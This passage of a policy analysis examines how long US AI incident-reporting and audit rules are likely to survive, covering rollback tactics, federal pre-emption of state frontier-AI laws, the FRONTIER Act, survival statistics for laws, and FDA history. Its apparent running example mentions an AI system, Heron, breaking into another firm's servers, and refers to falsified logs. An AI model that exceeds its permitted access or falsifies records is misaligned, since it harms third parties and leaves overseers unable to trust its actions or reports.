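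The act also bars the agency from issuing a rule that is "substantially the same" unless a new law authorises it. An agency that rushes out a late incident-reporting rule in November and loses it in March may therefore have less chance of having one in ten years than if it had waited. In the notation used earlier, $P(R_{10} \mid A)$ can be lower than $P(R_{10} \mid \text{not } A)$.

### Rollback without repeal

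A government that cannot repeal a duty may still be able to stop it from working. The most complete recent example is the Corporate Transparency Act, which required millions of companies to tell the Treasury who really owned them. Congress passed it in January 2021 by overriding a presidential veto with two-thirds votes in both chambers. In March 2025 the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the duty against domestic companies or American citizens, and later that month it issued an interim rule exempting them. Congress had not repealed any part of the act. The two-thirds votes gave the reporting duty very little protection once the Treasury no longer wanted the reports.

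Courts seldom intervene when an agency simply does not enforce a rule. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. Because the Treasury issued its exemption as a formal rule, it is easier to challenge than a quiet failure to open cases would be.

Congress can also leave a rule in place but remove the penalty for breaking it. Reconciliation, a procedure for budget bills, needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Repealing a reporting duty would probably not qualify, since it barely affects the budget, but changing a fine can. In July 2025 Congress used a reconciliation bill to set the maximum fine for missing federal fuel-economy standards at zero but left the standards in law. The same bill cut the ceiling on funding for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau by about half. Funding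 an office through fees on developers, as New York does, gives it some protection from a hostile budget committee, though a legislature can change the fee too.

Delaying a rule helps a government undo it most when companies have not yet spent money to comply. In January 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency adopted a rule that required some chemical plants to commission outside audits after accidents. The new administration postponed the rule until 2019. A federal appeals court struck down the postponement in 2018, but the agency repealed most of the requirements through the ordinary rulemaking process in 2019. By then companies had gained almost three years and avoided much of the spending that might have made them less eager for repeal.

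### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so inaction favors the law's opponents instead of its defenders. Forty-one senators can block the repeal of an ordinary federal statute, but renewing one that is about to expire takes a House majority, 60 senators and the president's signature.

The record of renewal is mixed, and one of the programmes that lapsed was similar to mandatory AI evaluation. From 2007 the Department of Homeland Security required high-risk chemical plants to assess their security and admit inspectors. Congress initially authorised the programme for three years, then extended it several times. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it again, but one senator objected to a quick vote, so the authority lapsed and inspections stopped.

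A federal law that encouraged companies to share information on cyber threats lapsed in October 2025 during a government shutdown, and Congress revived it temporarily the next month. The 1994 ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expired in 2004, at its ten-year limit, because Congress did not renew it.

Congress has made other temporary laws largely permanent. In 2006, it made permanent 14 of the 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act that were due to expire. It did the same for most of the 2001 tax cuts shortly after they expired at the end of 2012. Voters would have noticed a tax rise, and security agencies would have lost powers they used every day. These are well-known cases rather than a representative sample, so they don't show how often temporary laws are renewed, but they suggest that renewal requires people who rely heavily on the law as well as broad approval. An incident-reporting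 rule would be hard to renew if nobody read the reports.

Renewal gives legislators a regular occasion to correct a rule, which has some value when the technology changes this fast. A compulsory review without automatic expiry would provide much of the same benefit with less risk.

### Pre-emption without a statute

Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it. Congress can set a floor, which lets stricter state rules stand, or a ceiling, which overrides them. A federal ceiling is the quickest way to roll back California's, New York's and Illinois's AI laws because it needs no state legislator's vote.

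The first serious attempt to pre-empt state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium that Republicans put into a 2025 reconciliation bill, where it needed only a simple majority. The Senate removed it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The margin reflects opposition to that moratorium, which offered states no federal standard in return, more than opposition to pre-emption in general. Several later proposals drew support from both parties by adding a federal standard.

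The administration then tried to act alone. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on December 11, 2025, told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme. Such an order instructs federal officials and does not bind California. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has argued from the start that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

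To win in court, the task force must show that a state law conflicts with an existing federal law or violates the Constitution. One argument in the order is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states.

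On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. According to Broadband Breakfast, the statement would treat a law like Colorado's as pre-empted to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Policy statements explain how an agency reads the law but do not have the force of law. The executive order had asked the commission for a theory about state laws that make developers alter truthful outputs, on the ground that altered outputs deceive consumers. That theory fits incident reporting poorly, whatever its merits against Colorado's original act, because Larkfield can tell an emergency office about falsified logs without changing anything Heron writes.

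No court had settled these questions by the end of November 2026. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over Colorado's AI Act, but Colorado rewrote the act before any judge ruled. The suits may have contributed to the rewrite. If they did, the administration obtained a rollback without having to prove its legal theory.

Political pressure can also stop a bill before there is a law to pre-empt. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed requiring safety plans and 15-day incident reports from frontier developers. In February 2026 the White House sent the leader of the state Senate a memo saying it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. In NPR's *Trump wants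 a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026), Fiefia said the memo gave no explanation. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to reintroduce the proposal.

### Bills that trade federal duties for state powers

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". That month Sen. Blackburn's office also produced a broad draft that included a section on pre-emption. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the first detailed proposal to pair a freeze on state AI laws with binding federal duties on frontier developers.

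A discussion draft in Congress would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months. In return, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies build models but kept power over how people use them. The audit and transparency duties and the freeze on states would all have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

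Tying the federal duties to the freeze on state rules could have helped the duties survive. A developer that wanted the freeze to continue would have had a reason to support renewing the audits, at least if Congress refused to renew one without the other. But a later Congress could have separated them, and states would have been unable to build up their own rules for three years. If the federal duties and the freeze had both then lapsed, developers might have had fewer duties than if the act had never passed.

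Opponents concentrated on the freeze. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said in a statement quoted by Roll Call (2026) that the draft would turn a floor into a "federal ceiling". A letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states warned that technology companies would use the clause to challenge state measures in court. It was unclear which state laws the draft would preempt. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would leave existing state frontier laws such as Illinois's in place. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) noted that the Democratic leaders of a House commission on AI said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue.

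On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which has no sunset clause. Under Section 9, no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases.

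The word "new" is ambiguous. It could mean obligations that a state creates after the bill becomes law, which would spare California's SB 53, or any obligation beyond the federal ones. The bill bans enforcing state laws as well as adopting them, which supports the broader reading. The sponsors evidently intended that reading, since the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. A court would start with the text, though it might give the summary some weight.

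On paper, the federal FRONTIER Act would require more of Larkfield than California's SB 53 does. Larkfield would have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. SB 53 covers loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, while the FRONTIER Act has no such condition. Larkfield did not have to report to California when Heron broke into another firm's servers in May, because nobody was hurt. It might have had to report under the federal bill, depending on the meaning of "loss of control", which the bill does not define. The federal fine would also apply to smaller frontier developers that California's penalty clause omits.

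A change that ended three state reporting duties could therefore leave a stronger duty in their place. Its durability would then depend heavily on one official, a new under secretary whom the commerce secretary appoints. Several clauses would let a hostile or indifferent one weaken the system without asking Congress:

- The under secretary may raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending by regulation, but the bill gives no matching power to lower them.
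- Companies must report incidents through a channel that the under secretary has 180 days to set up. If the channel never opens, it is unclear how anyone could comply.
- The largest developers must hire a licensed independent verifier within a year of the first suitable licence. If the under secretary never grants one, that clock does not start.

The third gap would not end outside checking entirely, because a separate yearly audit does not depend on those licences. The bill also lets state attorneys general receive incident reports and sue for violations, a sensible precaution against federal inaction. But a state's lawsuit must pause if the federal attorney general sues over the same violations, and a weak federal settlement could end the matter.

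Meanwhile, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bargain. According to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, developers would have had a "duty of care" to design products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government might have been able to block an unsafe model. States could no longer have enforced their own laws on certain risks, such as help with biological weapons. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, added that the negotiators had published no text and that Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess.

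### From a ceiling to a floor

On November 19, after the elections, Trahan released an outline of a rewritten FRONTIER Act. It replaces the ceiling with a floor, so state laws more protective than the federal act would survive, and weaker ones would be preempted. Lau and colleagues relay a report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not published the full text by the end of November.

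The difference matters a great deal for durability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a federal reporting duty and three state ones each have a 70% chance of lasting ten years. Under a ceiling only the federal duty exists, so the chance that some duty remains is 70%. Under a floor that leaves all three state duties standing, and if their fates are independent, it is

$$1 - 0.3^4 \approx 0.99$$

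The four state duties would not really survive or fail independently, because one industry campaign could target all of them, and a later Congress could turn the federal minimum back into a limit that states may not exceed. The true figure would lie between the two figures. A duty that survived in only one state would cover only the developers within that state's jurisdiction.

When a federal act sets a ceiling on state rules, non-enforcement can do more damage than repeal. If Congress repealed the whole act, the states could legislate again, but if the Commerce Department merely stopped acting on reports, the act would remain in force and still block state legislation.

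Under a federal floor, it can be hard to decide when a state law is more protective. New York's 72-hour deadline matches the one in the July federal text, but the report goes to a different office, and lawyers could argue over whether a second recipient adds protection or only paperwork. California's 15-day deadline looks weaker, but developers there must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of risks from internal use, a duty the July text also contains. If judges must compare laws clause by clause, companies may spend years unsure which version applies. Trahan's final text could reduce that uncertainty by listing the state laws that survive or by naming an official to decide.

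### One national standard or many

Supporters of a single standard object mainly to the cost of complying with many different laws. Keith reports that Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, told the December panel in Washington that some online-safety laws require age checks while others restrict the personal data needed for those checks. He also feared that states would define AI products differently. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, says that innovators need certainty that only Congress can provide. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the June draft, warned in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* that a patchwork of 50 laws would make America fall behind China.

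The trade group's chief economist estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws as a whole, and most of the 131 that states passed in 2025 had nothing to do with testing frontier models.

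The cost argument is weaker for the rules at issue here. The heaviest duties fall on a few companies with revenues above $500 million, so Schruers's worry about small businesses hardly applies. A developer can also often satisfy several reporting laws by preparing one report to the strictest deadline. Conflicting audit requirements could still burden developers, especially if each state licensed its own auditors and demanded access to the same confidential systems.

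State legislators respond that Congress has already had time to act. Tracy Pennycuick, a Republican state senator in Pennsylvania, told NPR that the federal government "just takes too long". Angela Paxton, a Texas Republican, dislikes a patchwork of state laws and would welcome a strong federal one, but wants states to keep their powers until it exists. Fiefia calls states laboratories of democracy because Congress can copy whatever works. He also objects to a temporary freeze, because he considers three years a very long time in AI.

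But Fiefia also told the December panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, leaving child safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. This is a substantial concession, because evaluation and incident reporting for frontier models deal mostly with catastrophic risk. A model that can help someone attack a power grid is equally dangerous in every state, so there is a good case for a national rule. The case for a federal ceiling on state rules is weaker, since it also requires confidence that the federal rule will remain strong and that officials will enforce it under every later president. Butler's proposal does not require that confidence, because federal law would match the strongest state protections and courts would resolve only direct conflicts.

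### Votes in the next Congress

Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January 2027. They can keep a pre-emption bill they dislike from coming to a vote in either chamber, so a ceiling is unlikely to pass before 2029 without their consent. They cannot pass Trahan's floor by themselves, because they would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if every member voted.

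A veto is a serious possibility. In September Trump said the government already had adequate powers over technology companies, which Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) took as a sign that he would not sign new AI rules. If H.R. 9925 has not passed by early January, it will expire with the old Congress, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. On December 4, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that lawmakers still had not agreed whether federal rules should displace state ones.

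Democrats also won six more governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states. That makes further state laws more likely and gives industry a stronger reason to seek a federal deal. It may also make Democrats less willing to offer a deal that overrides state laws.

A bargain is still possible. Trump needs Democratic votes to pass a statute that limits state AI laws, and Democrats need either his signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto to create a federal testing and reporting duty. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, told AP that she sees "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress. The obvious trade would be to limit state laws only on catastrophic risk in exchange for binding federal duties. The July bill offered something close to this, but Trahan has since moved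 away from it.

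## Statistical studies: how long laws, orders and programmes last

A government may leave a law in place even when it has the votes to repeal it. To measure how often this happens, researchers have followed hundreds or thousands of laws, spending programmes, executive orders and agencies over decades and recorded which ones later governments ended. Their results can supply a base rate, meaning the frequency of repeal to assume before considering anything specific to AI, but they can't predict what will happen to a particular AI rule.

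### Referendums that could have gone either way

The effect of adopting a law is hard to measure by comparing places that have it with places that don't. A state that bans a pesticide, for example, probably has voters who would have supported a ban eventually. Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist then finishing his doctorate at Stanford, got around this by studying close referendums. His paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*, follows more than 800 state policies that Americans have voted on since 1900. Each vote was within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage, usually 50%.

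Economists call the method a regression discontinuity design. If 50.4% of voters approve a measure in one state and 49.6% approve a similar measure in another, the two electorates want nearly the same thing, but only the first state gets the law. Rain in one large city on polling day could have changed either result. Across hundreds of such votes, measures that narrowly pass and those that narrowly fail should therefore be alike on average except in the result. Some difference remains between a measure with 48% support and one with 52%. To remove most of it, the researcher estimates how later outcomes vary with vote share on each side of the threshold and measures the jump at the threshold.

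A century after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed, which supporters had got adopted later. Passing a referendum made a policy about 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or 100 years later. Stanford IRISS, a social-science institute that supported the research, reports that the effect held across a wide range of topics.

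This is an estimate of the effect of adopting a policy, and such estimates are much rarer than estimates of how long policies survive. On the day after the vote, the gap between measures that passed and measures that failed is 100 points by definition. Over the next century, repeal removes about 20 of those points and later adoption of the failed measures removes about 40. Later adoption therefore reduces the long-run effect of winning a close vote about twice as much as repeal does, and a researcher who counted only repeals would miss the larger part of the reduction. Most of the later adoptions happen in the first few years or decades, after which the gap hardly narrows.

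Municipalities that narrowly reject land conservation measures also partly catch up later. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, compared municipalities where a conservation referendum barely failed with those where one barely passed. Those where it failed went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums each and to pass about 0.28 more. If every measure were worth the same, they would have recovered a little over a quarter of what they lost in the first vote. On these figures most of the difference remains, though Gill and colleagues are right to conclude that advocates often reverse an initial defeat.

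Freitas-Groff checked whether the policies he studied lasted only because they were too trivial to repeal. He rated their importance on a five-point scale and looked at official forecasts of their effect on state budgets. Neither measure predicted how persistent a policy was. Estimated persistence rose when he left out policies that had arguably become obsolete, since legislatures often repeal those.

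The result applies most directly to close votes. In a later simulation, Freitas-Groff found that persistence after a century was about 25% smaller for measures with more than 55% support, because popular measures are more likely to pass eventually. The result may also apply less well to the AI statutes, because California's legislature generally can't amend a law that voters passed by initiative without their approval, but it can amend SB 53 in any session. Freitas-Groff also found a similar pattern in smaller samples of ordinary legislation, including bills in Congress, so the legal protection of referendums probably isn't the main explanation. But the failed bills in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, so it is less clear how much their initial failure mattered.

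### Attention and the challenge to policy feedback

Policy feedback theory predicts that a law lasts when it gives people reasons to keep it. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that policies gained support over time through their own effects, or that voters changed their minds in response to them. A decline in salience, the attention people pay to an issue, best fitted his data. Campaigners usually get a measure onto the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, and interest then falls back towards its normal level. Few people still care enough to spend time and money repealing a law that passed or reviving a measure that failed. A law that a state nearly rejected in 1920 can therefore still be in force because nobody has tried to repeal it since.

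Feedback could still occur in particular cases, even though he found no sign of it on average. The sample contains few policies on any one subject, so if one rule in twenty gained determined defenders, the average would barely change. Most of these measures also probably didn't create an industry that depended on them, as a compulsory audit might. His result is therefore stronger evidence against the general claim that policies entrench themselves than against the prediction that Illinois's auditors will lobby to keep their audits.

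If Freitas-Groff is right, a rule doesn't need defenders as long as nobody attacks it, so an incident-reporting duty that the public forgets could stay in law for decades. But public attention also pushes officials to staff the reporting office and read the reports. Without that attention, the duty could remain in force but fall out of use.

Some of his findings are also a warning for AI rules. Policies were less persistent if the press had covered them heavily before the election cycle or if they directly affected many people, though he describes the difference as modest. Heavy press coverage counts against frontier AI laws, but they directly affect few people because they bind only a handful of companies. Whether a policy passed or failed also made less lasting difference if legislators could easily adjust it up or down, as they can with taxes.

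### What a yearly risk of repeal adds up to

Most other studies of survival estimate a hazard rate, the yearly risk that a surviving rule ends. If the rate is constant at $h$, the share of rules still in force after $t$ years is

$$S(t) = (1-h)^t$$

Small yearly differences become large over a decade:

| Yearly hazard | In force after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
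| 2% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

At 2% a year, half the rules would still be in force after 34 years. At 10%, half would be gone in under seven.

A constant rate is rarely realistic, because new laws tend to be at more risk than old ones. Suppose that a rule has a 10% hazard in each of its first three years and a 2% hazard in each year after that. Its chance of lasting ten years is $0.9^3 \times 0.98^7$, or about 63%. Extrapolating the 10% rate from the first three years would give 35%. Because the rate falls, surviving the early years also improves a rule's prospects. Once the rule has reached its third anniversary, its chance of lasting another seven years is 87%, compared with 48% if the hazard had stayed at 10%.

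Hazards also jump when power changes hands. A rule might have a 1% hazard in ordinary years and a 15% hazard in any year when a hostile majority takes office. If that happens twice in a decade, the rule's chance of lasting the decade is $0.99^8 \times 0.85^2$, or about 67%. A constant 4% annual hazard would give about the same result, but here most of the risk falls in the two years when power changes hands. The rule's survival therefore depends more on how often hostile majorities take office than on its age.

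### Programmes, landmark laws, orders and agencies

Federal programmes provide the best evidence that age matters. In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) traced 2,059 federal programmes that Congress established between 1971 and 2003. According to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, a programme had a 4 to 5% chance each year of restructuring or termination during its first ten years, and about a 1% chance of termination alone. After roughly a decade, programmes became increasingly safe.

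At those rates, programmes are restructured much more often than they are terminated. Over ten years, about 90% would avoid termination, but only 60 to 66% would avoid both termination and restructuring. An AI rule that fared like the average programme would therefore probably still exist in ten years, but there is perhaps one chance in three that it would have been ended or substantially changed.

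Party control made a clear difference. Terminations spiked in Reagan's first year, after Republicans gained 35 House seats and control of the Senate, and cuts jumped again in the 1990s under a new conservative majority. Berry and colleagues also estimated the effect on spending. According to UChicago News, programme spending falls by around 4% when earlier majority parties lose an average of 10% of their seats. A hostile Congress could evidently reduce a programme's funding without ending it, although the average reduction was modest.

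Repeals of landmark laws are rarer and come in bursts. In *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead identified 89 major statutory repeals between 1877 and 2012, or about two every three years. That count doesn't give the chance that a major law will be repealed in a given year, because it doesn't include how many were in force. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) found that repeals spiked when the majority party was united and when it had just returned from a long period in the minority, as Republicans had after the 1994 elections. They then used survival analysis, a statistical method for studying how long things last, to estimate what led to earlier repeal. As they explain in LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?*, Congress was more likely to repeal a law as voters removed the coalition that had enacted it, and less likely to do so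 when the House and Senate were far apart.

The history of the Affordable Care Act illustrates the importance of party unity. Congress held more than fifty votes on repealing it between 2013 and 2016. In 2017, Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency, but the final repeal bill failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 51 because three Republicans opposed it. By this reasoning, a federal AI duty passed by a Democratic Congress would be most at risk from a united Republican majority that had spent many years out of power, and less at risk from a narrow, divided one that took over two years after the duty passed.

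Congress can also repeal a law without a change in party control. Econlib's *the 1989 repeal of an entitlement* points out that the repeal of the 1988 Medicare extension doesn't meet all of Ragusa's conditions for a successful repeal. Democrats controlled both chambers when the extension was passed and when it was repealed. Colorado's replacement of its AI Act is a closer example. The same governor signed both laws and Democrats held the legislature throughout, so a forecast based on party turnover alone would have missed the change.

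Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan's *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008) examines when Congress significantly amended major federal laws from the second half of the twentieth century. The timing depended on both later politics and the conditions under which Congress had passed the law. Laws passed under divided government, when different parties controlled the presidency and at least part of Congress, tended to be amended sooner. This may be because such laws contain compromises that each side wants to reopen when it gets the chance. Any federal AI law passed in 2027 or 2028 would come from divided government, so it would start with this disadvantage.

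Presidents leave most of their predecessors' executive orders in place. Sharece Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), which covers orders from 1937 to 2013, found that presidents were more likely to revoke an order if they were ideologically far from the president who issued it. Freitas-Groff notes that revocations in that research are even rarer than repeals in his own data. This fits his attention theory well, since presidents face almost no legal obstacles to revoking an order. The average can mislead, however, because many orders deal with matters like advisory boards or the hours of federal offices, which no incoming president has a reason to review. Biden's AI order, by contrast, was a campaign issue and lasted less than fifteen months.

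An agency that collects incident reports could disappear even if the duty to report remained. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) encouraged the view that agencies hardly ever disappear. It found that 148 of 175 federal agencies that existed in 1923 were still there fifty years later, a loss of about 0.3% a year. By contrast, David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) found that 62% of the federal agencies created after 1946 had ended by 1997. Agencies were at greater risk when opponents of the politicians who created them gained power.

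Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if the government abolished it or thoroughly changed its name, location and functions, so a reporting office could count as terminated after a reorganisation that moved its work elsewhere. The larger problem is that Kaufman started with agencies that had already survived until 1923 and checked them again in 1973, so he missed any that governments created and abolished in between. Patashnik similarly told the Niskanen Center, a policy institute, that people think programmes are immortal because they look at Social Security and forget the boring ones that ended.

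### Why older rules look safer

A falling hazard fits several explanations. Berry and Howell suggest policy feedback, in which interest groups and officials gradually build up around a programme and protect it. Freitas-Groff would expect the same curve because people lose interest. The hazard could also fall without any individual rule becoming safer, because the more fragile rules end first and leave the durable ones.

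Suppose a country passes 100 rules. Fifty have powerful opponents and a constant 20% chance of ending each year (their hazard), while the other 50 have no opponents and a constant 2% hazard. In the first year, 11 rules end, so the overall hazard is 11%. By the start of the sixth year, about 16 contested rules and 45 uncontested ones remain, and the overall hazard has fallen to 6.8%. After ten years, about five contested rules and 41 uncontested ones remain, and the overall hazard is 4.1%. The surviving rules look entrenched as a group because most of the contested ones have ended, but a contested rule in its eleventh year still has a 20% chance of ending that year.

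These explanations lead to different advice for somebody who wants an AI rule to last. If constituencies form over time, it makes sense to start audits quickly so that auditors have something to defend. If attention fades, the priority is to get through the first few years without provoking a fight. If the curve comes only from sorting, surviving for a while doesn't make a rule stronger, and its supporters need to find out which kind of rule they have. The programme statistics alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Freitas-Groff's evidence favours fading attention, though his data include few rules that created a new profession.

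### How far the figures carry over to AI rules

The attention theory may work less well for AI than for most subjects. A legislature normally passes a law near the peak of public interest, but interest in AI may still be rising. One way to see the effect is to split the hazard into two parts, the chance that someone seriously tries to undo the rule in a given year and the chance that the attempt succeeds:

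$$h = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt})$$

In an invented example, if opponents try to remove an obscure rule in 5% of years and succeed 40% of the time, its annual hazard of removal is 2%. A well-known AI rule might have better defenders, so that only 20% of attempts succeed, but if opponents try every other year, its annual hazard is 10%. The well-known rule is much less likely to last, even though each attempt to remove it is less likely to succeed.

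Heavy attention would also help failed bills return. In the notation used earlier, it lowers $P(R_{10} \mid A)$ and raises $P(R_{10} \mid \text{not } A)$, and both changes shrink the effect of adoption. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah, a second attempt that few supporters of an obscure measure would make. Freitas-Groff's 40 points therefore look like an optimistic starting estimate for AI rules, particularly in states that would probably have acted a few years later.

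State AI laws can also be ended by either the state legislature or Congress. If each year a state has a 2% chance of repealing its law and Congress has a 5% chance of displacing it, the law has about a 49% chance of lasting ten years, compared with 82% if only the state could end it. Some policies in the historical data faced the same risk, since Congress has always been able to override state laws. But few of them were the target of a presidential order and several bills in Congress within two years, as state AI laws have been.

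Dilution is probably a bigger danger than repeal, since the programme figures suggest that structural changes are three or four times as common as termination. Freitas-Groff counted a policy as still in place if some version of it was. That is sensible for a study of 800 policies, but it means that a rule weakened by new exemptions would count as having survived.

Technical change poses a risk to AI rules that hardly affects a land-conservation bond. A test for dangerous capabilities could remain compulsory after developers had moved to systems that it doesn't measure well. The rule would become less useful without a legislative vote or any change in the survival statistics. Technical change also gives the hundred-year results little practical use for AI rules. The next five or ten years matter most, since historical hazard rates are highest and failed measures are most likely to return in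 that period.

The hazard rate of AI laws themselves would be better evidence, but there are far too few laws to estimate it reliably. Counting each from its signing, the major state AI laws in Colorado, California, New York and Illinois have existed for a combined four to five years. If the replacement of Colorado's act counts as an ending, that is one ending in under five law-years, or more than 20% a year. With a single event, the true rate could easily be below 1% or above 50%. Colorado's act also wasn't a frontier AI law, so this figure is a poor guide to how long SB 53 will last.

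The historical studies are also mostly blind to enforcement. Consider again the invented reporting rule that was still in force after six years, but with looser terms and no staff. Each research design would classify its decline differently:

| Study | What it follows | Would it record the decline? |
|---|---|---|
| Freitas-Groff | State policies put to a close vote | No, because a version is still in force |
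| Berry and colleagues | Federal programmes and their budgets | Partly, if the office had its own budget line |
| Ragusa and Birkhead | Repeals of major laws | No, because nobody repealed it |
| Maltzman and Shipan | Amendments to major laws | Yes, if the changes were significant enough |
| Thrower | Revocations of executive orders | No, because nobody revoked it |
| Lewis | Federal agencies | Only if the office itself closed |

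None of these studies measures enforcement directly. The closest measure any of them uses is budgets, which don't show whether anyone opened an investigation. Nor could any of them detect that officials had stopped reading the reports. The programme study implies a 90% chance of avoiding termination over ten years, which is therefore best treated as the chance that a rule stays legally in force. The chance that a reporting rule still works after ten years must be lower, but these data can't show by how much.

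## Case histories of compulsory testing and audit in other industries

The history of a single rule can show who paid for it, who attacked it and when, and whether officials still relied on it decades later. The statistical studies leave these details out.

Case histories can also mislead, because people write more of them about rules that lasted. Suppose 40 industries faced compulsory tests and 10 of those rules survived for thirty years. If historians covered eight of the survivors and two of the 30 failures, a reader would see an 80% survival rate when the true rate was 25%. The reader might also conclude that strong agencies make rules last, because all eight survivors were backed by one, without learning that 20 of the failures the historians left out were too.

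The four American cases below are not a fair sample either. Drug trials, audits of companies' financial controls and bank stress tests are well known partly because they lasted. Outside audits of chemical plants are a useful exception, since governments keep adopting and removing them. All four are federal rules that followed a disaster or scandal, whereas three states passed frontier AI laws without a comparable one. Four cases can't show how often such rules survive, but they do show the order of events, and some predictions of policy feedback theory are about that order.

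### Drug approval

Since 1938, American drug companies had needed to show that a new medicine was safe. In 1962 Congress unanimously passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which also required them to prove that it worked. The law was a response to thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. The statute requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interpreted as two well-controlled clinical trials, according to STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*.

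Companies pay for the trials, and at first they fought the rule in court. The FDA applied the new standard to medicines already on sale, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Upjohn sued to keep one of its antibiotics on the market and lost, and in 1973 the Supreme Court upheld the agency's approach. Also in 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the amendments had cut the flow of new drugs by more than half and cost patients more than they saved. In 1988 AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters because people were dying while they waited for treatments.

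None of this removed the efficacy requirement, but it did produce faster ways to meet it. Under "accelerated approval", which the FDA created in 1992, a company can sell a drug for a serious illness based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, and confirm the benefit later. Congress loosened the standard in 1997 by allowing approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence. It tightened the standard in 2022 by letting the FDA require that the follow-up trial for an accelerated approval be under way before the drug goes on sale.

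The most important change for durability came in 1992, when companies began paying fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews in return. The fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of reviewing human drugs. The authority to collect them expires every five years, and Congress has renewed it every time, whereas it let the chemical-security programme lapse in 2023. Holland & Knight's *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization* (2026) describes the renewal as a bill that Congress and everyone else involved regard as "must pass". The current authority ends on September 30, 2027. The FDA and the industry have spent more than a year negotiating the next five-year agreement, which is due in Congress by mid-January, according to Mondaq's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026).

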